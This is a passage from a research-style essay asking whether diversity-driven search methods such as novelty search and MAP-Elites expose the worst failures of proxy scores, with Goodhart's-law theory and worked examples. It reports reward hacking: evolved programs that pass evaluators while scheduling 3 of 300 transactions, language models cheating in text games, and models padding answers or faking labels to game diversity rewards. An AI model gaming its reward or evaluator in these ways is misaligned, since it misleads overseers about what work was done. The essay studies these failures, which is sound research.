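# Does Searching for Diverse Solutions Find the Places Where a Proxy Fails Worst?

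## Proxies, goals and searches that reward difference

A search algorithm generates candidate solutions, scores them, and uses the scores to select what to try next. Some of these algorithms also reward a candidate for being unlike those already found. Sometimes the score is only a proxy for what the designer wants. One view is that rewarding difference then leads the search to the places where the proxy fails worst. The opposing view is that it changes which failures the search finds, but not how common or severe they are.

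Most of these methods come from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. Engineers now use related methods to train robots and game-playing agents, and to run systems in which a language model writes programs.

### What a search measures and what its designer wants

The proxy is the score a search can measure and select on, and the goal is what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of a student who copies another student's answers to get a good mark on homework and learns nothing. The mark is the proxy and learning the material is the goal.

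Suppose a teacher could measure learning directly, on the same hundred-point scale as the mark. An honest student might get a mark of 70 and score 68 for learning, while the copier gets a mark of 95 and scores 20 for learning. The gap is the proxy minus the goal, or M − G, which is 2 points for the honest student and 75 for the copier.

An exploit is a candidate that scores well on the proxy while failing the goal, such as the copier. A student who copies from a weak neighbour, gets 30 and learns nothing also has a 30-point gap between mark and learning, but nobody choosing students by their marks would pick that student. A large gap does harm through selection only when the candidate also scores well.

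Many exploits come from simulated robots. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was meant to learn to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The designer had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. In another example, the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

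A candidate can be odd without being an exploit. The same review describes a spectrum with the flipped block at one end and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol. No one had foreseen either solution, and the reviewers know of no objective way to tell the good kind from the bad.

### Convergent search and its dead ends

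Convergent search selects only on the proxy and tends to concentrate on one kind of solution. The simplest version repeatedly makes a small change to the current candidate, scores the result, and keeps whichever of the two scores higher.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the loop with a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. The task is to join 50 points with as many edges as possible without making a triangle or a cycle of four edges. The score is the number of edges minus a penalty for any triangles or four-cycles. A program starts from a random graph, adds or removes an edge, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It repeats this until no small change helps. This is called hill-climbing. Evolutionary algorithms usually do the same with a whole population, breeding from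 the candidates with the best scores.

Designers often add measures to keep such a population varied, but *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that these searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions and then stop improving.

Settling early matters more because a higher score doesn't always mean the search is closer to its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that the score is often misleading for ambitious problems, and they call it "deception" when following the score leads a search into a dead end. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious thing to try, but it doesn't work. To get free, you have to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards.

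The main test case is a maze. A simulated robot is scored on how close it is to the exit when time runs out. Some corridors lead almost to the exit but end in a wall. A robot at the end of one has a good score, and any small change that takes it back out lowers that score, so the search discards the change. A similar problem can arise with a two-legged robot. If the score is how far the robot gets before it hits the floor, the robots that fall the farthest score best early on, and building on those falls may not lead to anything close to walking.

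Dead ends and exploits are different faults in a score, though they can look alike. In the maze, the exit has the highest score, but following higher scores leads to a wall. A search that got past the wall would end up with what the designer wanted. With the Lego block, the flip already earns the reward for height, so nothing in the score would lead a more thorough search to abandon it. Researchers built searches that reward difference mainly to deal with dead ends. The dispute is about what these searches do when the score also has exploits.

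### Novelty search

Here, diversity-driven search means any search that rewards or preserves difference between candidates. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, is the purest case because it drops the score and selects only on difference.

A search that rewards difference needs a definition of "different". The experimenter picks some traits of a candidate's behaviour, and these traits are the dimensions of the behaviour space. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley usually used only the robot's final position, so two robots that stopped in the same corner counted as alike even if their control programs differed. The choice of traits matters a good deal. *Quality Diversity* (2016), a comparison of evolutionary methods in simulated mazes, also tried describing each robot by the compass direction it faced most often during each fifth of its run. A search can find every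 combination of these directions without any robot reaching the exit.

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Run every candidate in the current population and record its behaviour.
2. Give each candidate a novelty score, which is its mean distance in behaviour space to its k nearest neighbours. Neighbours can come from the current population or from the archive, a permanent store of past candidates that were novel when they appeared.
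3. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a set threshold.
4. Breed the next population from the most novel candidates, and start again.

As a formula, for a candidate x with nearest neighbours n₁ to nₖ and a distance d in behaviour space:

novelty(x) = [d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, nₖ)] / k

The experimenter chooses k by trial and error; the experiments in *Quality Diversity* used 20. The rules for adding solutions to the archive also vary. In *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters*, Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021) add a random sample of each generation's offspring to the archive instead of using a threshold.

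A small example shows how this differs from selecting on the score. Suppose a maze has its exit at (6, 11), measured in metres, and k is 2. Earlier robots in the archive stopped at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 6). A new robot, A, stops at (3, 7), at the end of a blocked corridor. Another new robot, B, stops at (6, 0), in a corner that no earlier robot had visited.

Robot A is 5 metres from the exit and robot B is 11 metres away, so a convergent search keeps A. Novelty search scores each robot by its mean distance to its two nearest neighbours. A's are at (3, 6) and (3, 4), at distances of 1 and 3, so A scores 2. B's are at (3, 4) and (0, 0), at distances of 5 and 6, so B scores 5.5 and novelty search selects B.

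The preference fades once B is in the archive. A later robot that stops on exactly the same spot has neighbours at distances of 0 and 5, so its novelty is only 2.5. Each visit to a region lowers the novelty of the next, and this is how the archive keeps the search from repeatedly exploring the same places. It is one reason Lehman and Stanley insist that novelty search is not a random walk.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search with no target need not wander forever, because there may be endlessly many control programs but far fewer behaviours. A robot in a maze, for example, can only stop where the walls allow. In the walking task, the robot soon runs out of new ways to fall over, and after that it can only do something new by staying up for a while. The argument is weaker where behaviours are plentiful and mostly useless, and Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for tasks in which the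 domain limits what a candidate can do. Their 2011 book chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, reports that the method beat search on the score in a range of mazes, though both succeeded less often in harder mazes.

Novelty search also has no means of improving on a good candidate once it finds one, because the score plays no part in selection. Paolo and colleagues call this the other side of its strength, since a region with no reward counts as much as one full of reward.

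### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites uses the score again. Mouret and Clune designed it to return a map of the best candidates of many kinds, whereas an ordinary search returns a single best candidate. In their running example, robot design, the score is speed, and the traits that define behaviour space are height and weight.

1. Divide behaviour space into cells, for instance by cutting height and weight into ranges.
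2. Generate some random candidates, score them, and put each in the cell it belongs to. If two land in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a varied copy of the candidate in it.
4. Score the copy and measure its traits to find its cell.
5. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or if its score is higher than the occupant's, and in the second case discard the occupant. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

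The candidate that holds a cell is that cell's elite, and the elites together make up the archive. Every elite in the archive has the same chance of being the next parent, however poor its score.

Suppose the map has four cells, one for each combination of tall or short and heavy or light. So far it holds a tall, light robot that moves at 3 metres a second and a short, light one that moves at 1.5. A varied copy of the tall robot is short and heavy, and moves at 0.4 metres a second. The algorithm keeps it because its cell is empty, even though it is the slowest robot in the archive. The next copy is short and light, and moves at 1.4 metres a second. The algorithm discards this one because the robot already in its cell is faster, even though it is more than three times as fast as the short, heavy robot.

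In MAP-Elites, candidates compete only with others in the same cell, but within each cell the higher score wins, as in convergent search. If the score has an exploit, MAP-Elites will favour that exploit in any cell where it appears. Novelty search gives an exploit no such advantage because it ignores the score when selecting candidates. Although the two methods belong to the same family, only MAP-Elites selects on the proxy, so a claim about "diversity" in general may not hold for both.

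The experimenter cannot request a candidate for a particular cell. Nobody knows beforehand which blueprint will give a robot of a certain height and weight, and some combinations may be physically impossible, so parts of the map can stay blank. But the method keeps designs that may serve as stepping stones. Mouret and Clune point out that the route to a good design in one cell may pass through quite different designs in other cells, which a search for a single winner would have discarded. Some users also want the map itself. A drug company, for example, may want to see how a drug's performance changes with the size of the molecule and the cost of making it.

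The basic rule has hardly changed since. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) still describes a rule in which each cell holds an elite, and a new solution enters if its cell is empty or if it beats the current elite. "Quality diversity" is the usual name for methods of this type.

### The same idea in agents and in program search

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. This can fail when rewards are rare, because an agent that acts at random may never find one. An exploration bonus is an extra reward for going somewhere unfamiliar. In one common form, which Paolo and colleagues summarise, the algorithm counts visits to each state and gives a larger bonus for the less-visited ones. The agent then tries to maximise the sum of the bonus and the ordinary reward.

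In program search with language models, a model writes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the system keeps the best programs and asks the model to edit them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which stores its programs in an archive modelled partly on MAP-Elites. *RankEvolve* (2026), which applies the method to document retrieval, gives the usual reason for keeping an archive, that always editing the best program so far would quickly stall the search. It sorts programs into cells by their length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) likewise builds its grid from features such as program complexity. A program can differ from its neighbours on these measures and still do much the same thing when it runs.

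Exploits also occur in these systems. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the top program on one scheduling task scored five times the baseline, although it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator accepted the result.

### The claim and the counter-view

The claim that diversity-driven search finds a proxy's worst failures starts from how designers choose proxies. A designer adopts a score after seeing that good scores go with good results among ordinary candidates. A search that rewards difference moves away from those candidates by design. If the proxy and the goal differ most among unusual candidates, a pattern called extremal Goodhart, such a search should find larger gaps between them than one that stays near ordinary candidates.

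On the counter-view, exploits come from flaws in the proxy and from pressure to score well on it, and convergent search applies plenty of that pressure. A search for diverse candidates may return a robot that slides, one that hops and one that shakes itself across the floor, while a convergent search returns a hundred versions of the slide. The diverse search's exploits are more varied, but they don't necessarily make up a larger share of its candidates, and the worst of them isn't necessarily worse than the slide.

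## What "the tail" means and how exploitation is measured

The claim is that diversity-driven search finds a proxy's worst failures in "the tail". That term can mean at least three things, and a search can reach one of them without getting near the others.

### Three meanings of "the tail"

"The tail" can mean the candidates with very high proxy scores. It can also mean the candidates that are rare under the reference distribution, which is the set of ordinary candidates on which the designer saw the proxy track the goal. A third meaning is the edge of behaviour space, where at least one of the chosen traits is at its maximum or minimum.

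*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to map gaits that a six-legged robot could fall back on after leg damage. The score was walking speed. The behaviour space had six dimensions, one for each leg, each recording the share of time that leg touched the ground, in steps of a quarter from 0 to 1. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the finished map held about 13,000 gaits. Speed is not used to assign gaits to cells, so there is no reason to expect the fastest gaits at the edge of the behaviour space.

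If the reference distribution is what such robots ordinarily do, it includes standing as well as walking. A robot that stands still has all six feet on the ground all the time, which puts it in a corner of behaviour space even though standing is ordinary and the robot's speed is zero.

Now suppose the robot hops on the spot, with all six feet in the air half the time. This gait is rare, and no engineer would build it. But it scores zero too, and it sits in the middle of behaviour space, close to the standard walk in which the robot steps on three legs at a time.

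Examples of very high scores that aren't rare are harder to find. The best gaits from the map moved the undamaged robot at 0.32 metres a second, against 0.24 for a standard hand-designed walk, and a gait that is sufficiently faster than ordinary ones is rare for that reason alone. But many proxies have a maximum score. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained small language models on several tasks, including school maths problems with right or wrong answers. A model trained without any reward for diversity got 76.8% of them right at the first attempt. The top mark was therefore the most common, and a correct answer of average length is neither rare nor extreme.

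The three meanings are easy to confuse because some memorable candidates belong to more than one tail. In the six-legged robot's map, one cell was reserved for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the researchers expected it to stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a humanoid robot. After researchers removed the rule that ended a trial when its torso dropped too low, the robot learned to slide along on its hips with its feet in the air.

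Both gaits are rare and at the edge of behaviour space. Neither needed a very high score to be kept. The elbow-walker, for example, only had to be the fastest gait in its own cell. The elbow-walker also isn't clearly an exploit, because Cully and colleagues wanted spare gaits for a damaged robot, and walking without feet might be a useful one.

The edge also moves when the experimenter picks different traits. Cully and colleagues also described gaits by the orientation of the robot's body, and by six traits drawn at random from a list of 63. The robot still recovered from damage about as well. A gait can be at the edge under one description and in the middle under another, even though the gait and its gap stay the same.

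### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops tracking what it measures once people use it as a target. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, split this into four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave simple models of them. Causal and adversarial Goodhart arise when someone intervenes in the system or has goals of their own. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection on a proxy, so they matter most for a search algorithm.

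Regressional Goodhart means that selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. The model is:

M = G + noise

Suppose the candidates' goal values follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and the same standard deviation. Then, on average, half of the amount by which a candidate's score exceeds 50 is noise. A candidate that scores 60 has an expected goal value of 55 and an expected gap of 5, while one that scores 90 has an expected goal value of 70 and an expected gap of 20.

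The gap is bigger at a score of 90, but so is the goal value, so choosing the highest-scoring candidate still makes sense. This is why Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four kinds, though also the hardest to avoid. The optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to disappoint, is an example. Regressional Goodhart concerns the tail of very high scores. In this model the expected gap depends only on the score, so a bizarre candidate and an ordinary one that both score 60 have the same expected gap.

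Extremal Goodhart differs in that the relation between proxy and goal breaks down where the proxy is extreme or the candidates are unlike those first observed. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for skill at basketball. Among ordinary people, taller players tend to be better. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The effect doesn't occur when two traits jointly follow a normal distribution, but it does appear if a boundary cuts the distribution off, as in Garrabrant's example of points confined to a ball.

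Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the designer's model of the relation is too simple. Suppose x bags of fertiliser add x − 0.01x² tonnes to a harvest. A farmer tries up to five bags, finds that five add 4.75 tonnes, and concludes that each bag adds about a tonne. The farmer then uses the number of bags as a proxy for extra tonnes. At 50 bags the proxy is 50, the real gain is 25 tonnes, and the gap is 25. At 100 bags the proxy is 100 and the real gain is zero. The same formula holds throughout, but the squared term was too small to notice in the trials. The same error can occur when a machine-learning system fits a simple curve to a narrow range of data.

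The other way is a change of regime, in which the relation itself changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Suppose it is accurate up to 40 metres a second and reads 10 too low above that. A wind of 55 then reads as 45, and anyone who predicts storm damage from the readings will underestimate the damage. More data from calm days would not help, because the gauge is accurate on those days and the farmer's kind of error isn't present.

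The gap for that wind is 45 − 55 = −10, so the proxy is too low. A broken relation produces exploits only where it makes the proxy too high. The same paper's other example uses height above the ground to predict wind speed. Someone could learn the correct relation near the ground and still be wrong above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest layer of air, in which the ground affects the wind.

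An over-simple model fails mainly on rare candidates. The farmer's rule fails outside the range of the trials, and how badly it fails depends on how far outside a candidate lies. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime, the boundary is a particular value of the proxy, so the failure occurs at very high scores. Their verbal description is broader and includes measures that work only in some regions of the space. For instance, a speed estimate might go wrong whenever a robot is upside down, whatever speed it gives. In that case, the change of regime is also a problem of rare candidates.

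For both forms, the edge of behaviour space matters only when the traits the experimenter chose happen to lead out of the reference distribution. Low foot contact, for example, led to the elbow-walker, but full foot contact leads to a robot standing still. An unusual candidate must also score well before it counts as an exploit.

Papers use these terms differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a failure extremal when pushing the proxy further makes the real outcome worse. For the farmer, that starts at 50 bags, where the harvest peaks, although the rule is already wrong by 25 tonnes there. The sign of the gap also varies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy, so an exploit has a negative gap.

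### Four measures of exploitation

If two searches both find exploits, the question of which is worse has at least four answers:

- Discovery chance is the probability that a run finds at least one exploit.
- Exploit share is the fraction of candidates that are exploits.
- Severity is the gap of the candidate that someone finally selects or uses.
- Exploit variety is the number of different kinds of exploit found.

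Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) use a measure close to discovery chance in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and wrote software to flag any language model that took one. Their "hack rate" is the chance that a series of games includes at least one cheat. It averaged 17.2% across 12 models and four types of cheat.

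The chance of finding an exploit depends heavily on how long a run lasts. If each candidate has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exploit, a run of 100 candidates finds at least one about 10% of the time, and a run of 1,000 does so about 63% of the time. A fair comparison between two searches must therefore give them the same budget. In real runs, candidates may not be independent, because finding one exploit can make the next more likely. When Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, those that cheated often needed several games to discover the trick, and then almost always used it again.

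Exploit share depends on whether you count all the candidates a search evaluates or only those it keeps. Suppose a MAP-Elites run evaluates 1,000 candidates and fills 100 cells, and 400 of those candidates are exploits that all belong in the same cell. The final archive keeps at most one of them, so exploits make up 40% of the candidates evaluated but no more than 1% of those kept.

These measures can diverge widely in practice. In the scheduling task that Oved and colleagues audited, the top 69 distinct programs in the worst run all used the same exploit, and over a third of the run's candidates had its score. Exploit share was therefore high, but those 69 programs add only one to exploit variety. The exploit scored 21,277, while the best programs that scheduled every transaction scored about 4,400. Yet an exploit was the best program in only 3 of the 120 runs on that task. On another task,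 distributing requests among servers running a language model, the best program failed the check in 22 of 120 runs, and the evaluator would accept a program that served only 2% of requests.

Oved and colleagues argue that the number of winning exploits is the measure that matters, because selection takes the best program, not the average one. That is a good reason to look beyond exploit share when someone will use only the winner. But their count only measures how many runs ended badly, not how severe each failure was.

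To count kinds of exploits, a researcher also needs a rule for when two exploits are the same kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, warns against pooling different mechanisms into one rate. It recommends that researchers report what they counted, how many runs they did, and how they decided that something was an exploit.

Suppose a convergent search and a diverse search each test 1,000 candidates. The convergent search finds 400 exploits, all of one kind, and the diverse search finds 40 exploits of eight kinds. Each search finally selects a candidate with a gap of 5.

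| | Convergent search | Diverse search |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits among 1,000 candidates | 400 | 40 |
| Exploit share | 40% | 4% |
| Exploit variety | 1 | 8 |
| Severity | 5 | 5 |

The diverse search has one-tenth the exploit share and eight times the exploit variety. A critic of diverse search could cite the eight kinds of exploit, and a defender could cite the drop from 400 exploits to 40, but neither figure shows which search finds the worst failures. Severity measures that, and it is the same for both searches.

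The table has no row for discovery chance because one run of each search isn't enough to estimate it. Both runs found an exploit. If 60 of 100 convergent runs and 90 of 100 diverse runs found exploits, the estimates would be 60% and 90%.

Severity leaves out exploits that nobody uses. The diverse search might have tested a candidate with a gap of 12 whose score was too low to win, and the search's severity would still be 5. That severity would change if the user wanted the whole archive and used that candidate. Variety matters more to someone trying to repair the proxy, because a single fix might remove all 400 copies of one exploit, while eight kinds of exploit could need eight fixes.

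### When a search fakes variety

The definitions are harder to apply when the measure of diversity is what fails. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system in which a language model writes programming puzzles. A second model labels each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, chosen from a list of 20. ACES stores the puzzles in an archive based on MAP-Elites, with one cell for each of about 21,700 possible combinations of skills.

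ACES scores each puzzle by its difficulty, which is the percentage of 50 attempts that a solver model fails. It discards any puzzle that the solver never solves. To make a new puzzle, ACES picks a cell at random, gives the writing model examples from nearby cells, and prompts it for a hard puzzle with the cell's combination of skills.

In early experiments, the writing model produced simple, generic puzzles whose descriptions listed the requested skills, even though solving them didn't require those skills. The labelling model labelled the puzzles according to their descriptions and put them in cells for rare combinations of skills. The system then used these puzzles too often as examples for later ones, so the misleading descriptions spread. In a later account by Dharna and colleagues, the false claims were comments in the code, and the archive had started with only three puzzles. Most of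 the cells filled up, and the system seemed to be producing a huge range of puzzles, but much of its output was irrelevant code.

ACES has two proxies, one for difficulty and one for diversity, and this trick exploits the second. If 1,000 cells are filled but the puzzles really cover only 50 combinations of skills, the gap on the diversity measure is 950. There may be no gap on difficulty, since an easy puzzle can get an accurately low score. The puzzles aren't rare either, because language models tend to write simple, generic puzzles, and only the labels make these ones look unusual.

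By contrast, Pourcel and colleagues describe an exploit of the difficulty score that would be in the tail of very high scores. A puzzle could accept answers at random, one time in 50, so the solver would fail about 98% of the time however good its answers were. The puzzle's difficulty would then be about 98 out of 100. The researchers did not see this happen in their experiments.

Chen and colleagues ran into faked variety when training a model directly. For each question, their method samples several responses and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then rewards the model for the volume that the vectors span, as well as for the quality of the responses. For two responses whose vectors have length 1 and similarity s, the basic diversity measure is:

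diversity = 1 − s²

Two correct solutions to the same maths problem are usually similar. If their similarity is 0.9, their diversity is 0.19. If adding an unrelated passage to each lowers their similarity to 0.3, their diversity rises to 0.91.

When the reward for quality depended only on the final answer, the model learned to do something very similar. It solved the problem correctly and then added random or irrelevant text. For example, after working out that Gretchen had 110 coins, it went straight on to an unrelated question about powers of 5. Chen and colleagues then gave less credit for diversity when a response had little to do with the question, but the model padded its answers with superficially related text instead. After correctly adding up the length of Bobby's lunches and breaks, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

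The padded answers get the top mark for the task because they are correct, as do most ordinary answers. The gap on the task's proxy is therefore zero if the goal is a correct answer. There is a gap if the goal is a response that someone would want to read, but the padding raised only the diversity reward, not the mark. The problem went away when the researchers used a reward model, a separate model that scored the quality of the whole response.

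Such cases also make it harder to measure the variety of exploits. If a researcher sorted the ACES puzzles by their labels, one trick repeated with different false descriptions could count as hundreds of kinds of exploit. The count has to use a measure that the search did not optimise. Pourcel and colleagues took this precaution when they measured the diversity of the puzzles themselves, by also comparing the puzzles using several text-representation models that the search had not used.

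Faked variety is a real drawback of rewarding difference, since a convergent search has no diversity measure to exploit. But the mislabelled puzzles were easy and the padded answers were correct, so neither case is evidence that diverse search reaches the places where the task's own proxy fails worst.

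## The argument that diverse search reaches the largest gaps

The argument has four premises:

1. The designer checked the proxy on ordinary candidates.
2. Larger gaps between proxy and goal are possible elsewhere.
3. Pressure for diversity moves the search elsewhere.
4. Something then selects by the proxy among the candidates found.

If all four hold, the selected candidate should have a larger gap than the designer saw when checking the proxy.

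Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, raise a related worry about searches that keep producing new kinds of things with no fixed end point. Such a search often selects candidates using only a guess about what will eventually lead to the result the designer wants. Biological evolution, for example, favoured survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many outcomes. They argue that such indirect incentives are harder to control than a score intended to express the goal, but they make no claim about the size of the gaps.

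### Designers check proxies on ordinary candidates

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and write a score that captures the goal within it. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The goal is to keep commuting times short, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy is sensible. A proxy learned from human ratings is also based on a limited range of behaviour, because people can only rate the behaviour they are shown.

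The designer could also check the proxy on strange candidates, but this helps only with the kinds of strangeness that the check includes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an automated search for extra rewards that would help an agent learn. The selected reward worked on the training tasks and on one task held back for testing. But when the agent had a reset action that had not been available during the search, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

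A diverse search can serve as a more thorough checker. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tried this on an artificial map of 576 cells where they knew the worst failure in each cell. They explored the map with MAP-Elites and counted a cell as repaired once the search reached it. The worst remaining failure was 95% as severe as the original worst at both 55% and 82% coverage, and 62% as severe at 96% coverage. Most cells were harmless and a few were very bad, so the percentage covered gave little indication of whether a bad one remained.

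They also prove that the fraction of cells covered can never, by itself, guarantee anything about the worst cell. A guarantee needs an extra assumption, that similar candidates have similar gaps. Suppose every possible candidate lies within a distance r of one that someone has checked, no checked candidate has a gap above ε, and the gap changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then:

largest possible gap ≤ ε + L × r

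If ε = 0.02, L = 0.5 and r = 0.2, no gap can exceed 0.12. But a designer rarely knows L, and an abrupt change of regime can make L very large. So the premise holds only in a weaker form. Checking varied candidates shrinks the unchecked region but does not necessarily remove the part with the largest gaps.

### What a correlation guarantees

The next premise is that larger gaps are possible away from the ordinary candidates. Laidlaw and colleagues define precisely what it means for a proxy to track the goal. They start from a base policy, a rule for choosing actions that represents ordinary behaviour, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is "r-correlated" if it has a positive correlation of r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy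 never reaches.

They then prove a floor on how well a new policy does by the goal:

goal gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of its standard deviation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. It is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows quickly if the new policy favours situations that are rare under the base policy.

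Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved on this floor. They asked what the worst true reward could be, given the observed correlation, and trained the agent to do as well as possible against it. Writing P for the proxy gain, their result is:

goal gain ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

A simple example of selection is to draw n ordinary candidates and keep the one with the highest score. In this example, r is 0.8 and χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The last column of the table gives the real gain when proxy and goal jointly follow a normal distribution.

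| Candidates drawn | Proxy gain | χ² | Floor on goal gain | Goal gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | +0.54 | +0.93 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | +0.05 | +1.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 499 | −10.7 | +2.59 |

With 5 candidates, the correlation alone guarantees that selecting by the proxy improves the goal by about half a standard deviation. With 20, it guarantees almost no improvement. With 1,000, the guaranteed minimum is more than ten standard deviations below the ordinary average, although the goal improves by 2.59 standard deviations in the jointly normal case.

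So a low floor means only that the correlation can no longer rule out a bad result, not that one is likely. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about situations that the base policy never visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward there, so the worst case can be arbitrarily low. By the same reasoning, the actual reward could also be very high. These theorems limit the loss near the reference distribution but don't show that distant candidates are bad.

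### Whether distant candidates are worse in practice

Some distant candidates are certainly bad. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy alone in five settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small tomato-watering game. In all five, the true reward fell below that of the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised the average speed because highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, a penalty for commuting time, fell from about −2,300 to about −57,400. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the designer would not have seen this failure in ordinary traffic.

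But several of these settings were already known examples of a proxy going wrong, so they can't show how often proxies go wrong. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea. The researchers generated many small environments at random and made proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

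Their explanation is geometric. The behaviours possible in an environment form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first this usually raises the true reward too. Each time the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

Distant candidates are sometimes better. *GARDO* (2025) describes a method for training image generators with a bonus for diversity. The bonus led the model to produce kinds of images outside its initial data distribution, and its results improved on both the proxy and quality measures it wasn't trained on. The method also restrains the model where the proxy looks unreliable, so this doesn't test diversity without safeguards.

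However, the premise is very hard to rule out as a possibility. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ever ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They prove that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, some other proxies are also unhackable.

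Their example of a cleaning robot shows why the available policies matter. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order. If the robot must clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order and can only choose when to stop, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. A search that finds new ways of behaving could therefore make a safe proxy hackable. However, the theorem covers only the order of policies, so a trivial ranking mistake counts as much as a disastrous one.

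The premise also assumes that errors depend on where a candidate lies. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a proxy that equals the goal plus an error independent of it. If very large errors are extremely rare (a "light-tailed" error), even very hard selection still works. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), hard selection mostly finds candidates with large errors. In either case, if the errors have the same distribution everywhere, moving to unusual candidates doesn't make large errors more likely. The argument for diverse search depends on the extremal pattern, in which the relation between proxy and goal breaks down away from ordinary candidates.

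### Garrabrant's disc

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an abstract example of this pattern, and adding numbers makes the argument easier to test. In this version, the proxy u and the goal v each follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Candidates can exist only inside a disc of radius 5, where u² + v² is less than 25. The disc excludes only a few in every 10,000 ordinary draws, so a designer looking at a sample would probably not notice it.

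Two searches each draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy value. The first draws ordinary candidates, and the second draws evenly over the whole disc, as an idealised diverse search might.

| How the search draws | Proxy u of the winner | Goal v of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draws | about 3.2 | about 2.6 | about 0.6 |
| Even draws over the disc | about 4.9 | 0 on average | about 4.9 |

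(The figures for ordinary draws ignore the edge of the disc, which lowers u and v by about 0.1 at most.)

The diverse search easily scores higher on the proxy but loses all of the goal value. Under the ordinary relation, a candidate with u = 4.9 should have v = 0.8 × 4.9, or about 3.9. But that point lies outside the disc, which only allows v between about −1 and 1 at u = 4.9.

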